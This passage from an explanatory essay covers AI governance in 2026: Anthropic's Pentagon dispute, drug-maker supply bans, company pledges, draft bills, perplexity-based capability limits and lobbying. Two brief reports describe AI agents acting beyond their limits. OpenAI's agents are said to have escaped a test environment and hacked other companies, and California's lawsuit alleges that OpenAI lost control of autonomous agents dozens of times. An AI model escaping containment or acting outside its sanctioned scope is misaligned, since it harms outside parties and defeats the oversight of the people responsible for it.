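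On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. On 20 November, with the petition still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

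### What the two bans changed

There is no public evidence that Anthropic's terms ever stopped the Pentagon from doing something it wanted to do. The department said it did not plan either forbidden use, and Anthropic could not have seen a breach on a classified network. Unless a whistleblower revealed a breach or the department asked for an exception, the bans depended on officials choosing to obey them.

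Refusing to change the terms had larger effects. Before the March injunction, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a Food and Drug Administration contract. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers advised government contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

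It is less clear how far the Pentagon stopped using Anthropic's models. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says the Pentagon cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude, but government lawyers told Lin that the government had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. She cited news reports from April that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. Officials evidently still wanted the company's best technology while Hegseth was calling the company a danger.

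Anthropic refused to supply Claude for the two uses it opposed, a choice the atomic scientists of 1945 never had. But its refusal could not prevent mass surveillance or autonomous warfare using another company's model, and Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other suppliers.

### What OpenAI accepted

Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. The extracts it published allowed "all lawful purposes", but also referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. After criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced additional wording in early March that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Elon Musk's company xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard a few days before the break.

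OpenAI said that, in addition to the contract, it would rely on running its models only in the cloud, keeping its own safety software in place and involving staff with security clearances. If these arrangements work as described, OpenAI may be better able to notice or block a forbidden use than Anthropic was. The Pentagon could therefore reject Anthropic's written bans and still accept a supplier with more technical control.

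In an internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and accused the company and the department of lying about it. He was writing about a competitor that had just taken business Anthropic had refused, which is a reason for some caution about his judgement. But his objection to "any lawful use" also applies to OpenAI's original wording. If existing law permits a new kind of surveillance, a contract term that only repeats the law will permit it too. OpenAI's later addition goes further, although much depends on how the government interprets "intentional" and "surveillance".

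### Drug makers and American executions

Drug companies have also refused to supply American governments for a particular use. Hospira was the only American maker of sodium thiopental, an anaesthetic used in lethal injections, until it stopped producing the drug in January 2011. It had planned to make the drug in Italy, but the authorities there wanted a guarantee that it would not be used in executions. States turned to pentobarbital. In response, its Danish manufacturer, Lundbeck, told its distributor in July 2011 not to supply prisons in states that carried out lethal injections. Other buyers had to promise not to resell the drug. Pfizer imposed similar controls on several of its drugs in 2016.

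States found substitutes. Some bought pentobarbital from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order, and passed laws to hide the suppliers' names. Others used midazolam, a sedative, which contributed to several prolonged or visibly botched executions. Some used methods that did not depend on drug companies. Alabama carried out the first execution with nitrogen gas in January 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in March 2025.

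The companies still caused delays, and courts sometimes helped them. In 2018 a Nevada judge halted an execution after Alvogen said the state had obtained its midazolam by deception, but federal courts refused to stop Nebraska from using drugs that Fresenius Kabi believed were its own. Executions fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, partly because of the drug shortage and partly because of court challenges and a long decline in new death sentences. By 2025 there were again more than 40 a year.

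Drugs expire and each dose works only once, so the manufacturers could put pressure on states every time they needed more. A model already on a classified network keeps working, although it gradually falls behind newer ones. Anthropic also had less influence because the Pentagon had another AI supplier within hours, whereas states spent years looking for new drugs and methods.

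## AI companies' pledges and appeals for common rules

After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies to resist similar pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A similar protest had worked at Google in 2018, and for more than six years afterwards the company publicly promised not to build AI for weapons.

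### Promises that rivals had not made

Google made its promise because of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees objected to the company's part in it, and some resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir. Google also kept selling to the military, and in 2022 it was one of four companies to win shares of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

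Google deleted the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post that "there's a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead. OpenAI had removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy in January 2024, though it still forbade customers to develop weapons.

In 2023 Anthropic made the more drastic promise to pause training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped the promise in February 2026, the same month it held out against the Pentagon. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic is not known to have paused training under the old policy, so outsiders never saw whether it would keep the promise.

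Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The table gives made-up values for one of two evenly matched companies.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the company gains a point by continuing. The rival faces the same choice, so both continue and score 1 each, although both would have scored 3 by pausing. A law that penalized continuing by two points would change the bottom row to 2 and −1, so pausing would be better in either case.

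A company whose leaders fear losing control of AI may value racing ahead less. If continuing alone were worth only 2 to them, they would pause as long as they trusted the rival to do the same, and reliable inspections might be enough without a penalty. Several companies now describe themselves this way. Outsiders can't easily tell whether they mean it, which is a reason to have penalties as well.

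Amodei thinks competition can also improve behaviour. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice, attracts good staff because of it, and so pushes other companies to copy it. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks within about eight months of Anthropic's, which is some evidence for this effect. But they copied the practice of having a framework, and Anthropic still did not trust them to pause if it paused.

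Some AI companies have paused or delayed work on their own for short periods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had to pause model training in July 2026 after its agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models again in September. Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January, and now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research that would improve later ones. A company can sustain a delay of weeks or months more easily than an indefinite halt.

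### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI disclosed the July escape, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signers by the next day (Nolan, 2026) and 1,324 a few days later (Willison, 2026). The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, according to SmarterX, an AI education company. OpenAI and Anthropic both issued statements of support.

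The signers asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and unlike Paul Berg's committee in 1974, they did not name any work to stop, so nobody could break the appeal. But the appeal showed that senior people at rival companies would say publicly that they might need to slow down together, which made more specific proposals easier to put forward.

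The companies were less united on other rules. Earlier in July, many in the industry signed a letter defending open-weights models, but Anthropic did not. Willison reports that Anthropic published its own position three days later, denying that it had ever sought a ban on such models but calling for action against large-scale distillation. Any agreement on pace would have to settle this disagreement, because open copies could undercut the agreement.

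### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

In October Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's first attempt at a federal law, which the company had given to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but the companies could pay them. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

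In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that Anthropic's bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That criticism seems right about the word "imminent", because a model that could help someone build a weapon in a year's time might be very dangerous without meeting the test.

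Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft bill put the company's existing proposals into legislative text for offices that had asked to see them, and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a draft shows legislators what a company would settle for. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill. On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*.

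By then he had published a much tougher plan under his own name. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its provisions:

1. A company would assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a commercial release, and also training or use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a set procedure.
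3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. A company might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days.
5. A further law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

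The second provision goes well beyond the October draft because it covers models that a company never sells and drops the requirement of imminent disaster. The fifth is the vaguest, since it specifies neither a rate nor a way to measure one.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would combine the American rules with tighter controls on China's access to chips and data centres. He concedes that self-regulation is not enough, since "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while he wants every company to accept 60 to 90, which gives some idea of how much more a company will do if its competitors must do the same.

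### Measuring the limit

On 30 November, OpenAI made a rival proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control.

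They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed a week earlier. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where N is the number of tokens in the test and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

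OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of their training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports the losses from Pachocki's essay, and the last column shows them as perplexity.

| Stage | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| Models begin solving open problems in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
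| Next range, which pretraining advances might reach from 2027 | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

When a limit is a single number, everyone can see whether a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed OpenAI's disclosure of perplexity scores, which put OpenAI at some disadvantage by showing competitors where it stood. But he pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed GPT-5.2.

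In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit. He argued that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could game it, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for successful answers. His example was OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan warned that relying on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". If he is right, a badly chosen limit could make AI less safe even if every company obeyed it.

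Companies also test on different code and divide text into tokens differently, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI may not be comparable to a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic. Measuring loss per character would solve part of this problem, but the companies would still need a common test that none of them had trained on, and someone to keep it secret and run it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking other measures, such as how much of the research AI does by itself and how well people oversee it. These are closer to the danger Amodei describes but harder to reduce to one number.

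Altman and Brockman said that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but OpenAI did not say where that limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it. Kaplan's post at least includes independent testers and evaluators inside each company. Competitors who agree privately to restrict their products may break antitrust law, so they have a practical reason to want a government involved.

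### Agreements without penalties

Companies have made two broader agreements in 2026. One is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which Altman said they had agreed to establish safety standards and best practices. Amodei said the accord also advocated embedding evaluators across the industry.

The other agreement was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A company could cite the words "where appropriate", or the competitors who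 stayed out, as an excuse to ignore the Call.

### The capture objection

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. An established company can pay for evaluators, tests and waiting periods more easily than a new one. A rule that slows everyone may also preserve the leader's advantage, and independent testers ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first that month. Action against distillation, which Anthropic also wants, would protect its products from cheaper copies.

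These points justify suspicion of the plan's details, but they don't show that the plan is wrong. A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be useful, as with Meta's call for common limits on teenagers' use. Amodei's rules would apply to frontier companies, including his own, and would let the government stop Anthropic from training a model. The charge of regulatory capture applies better to the October draft, which would have set a high threshold for government action and overridden some stricter state laws.

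Other critics think Anthropic's behaviour discredits its appeals. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster. Amodei admits to a tension, since leading the industry gives Anthropic more influence over safety but also speeds up the field. The signers could reasonably reply that Anthropic alone decides when that influence justifies speeding up the field.

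The administration has not taken up the proposals. Trump said in early November that he didn't mind "guardrails" if the United States stayed well ahead of China, then told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Terry (2026) reported "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, written for the conservative National Review.

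### Lobbying money and enacted laws

Companies and their executives have funded opposing sides of the debate over AI rules. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate state rules and wants a lighter national framework, said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million. Its major backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence ten months later. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections, supporting industry-friendly candidates. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

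Ordinary lobbying cost less. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million lobbying the federal government. Meta spent more than $26 million, though that figure covered all its business.

Opponents of regulation within the industry have prevailed on the strictest rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down and would have let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After it was amended, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it regulated models based on their size and not on how people used them.

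A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law turns a company's promises into legal duties, but the company can rewrite those promises if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. New York passed a similar law, which takes effect in January 2027.

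The European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce this in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the law.

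Congress has enacted none of the main provisions in Amodei's plan. The industry also failed to get a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. States have continued to act, and on 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing.

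Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that he expected the administration to veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto would require a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might now support safety rules.
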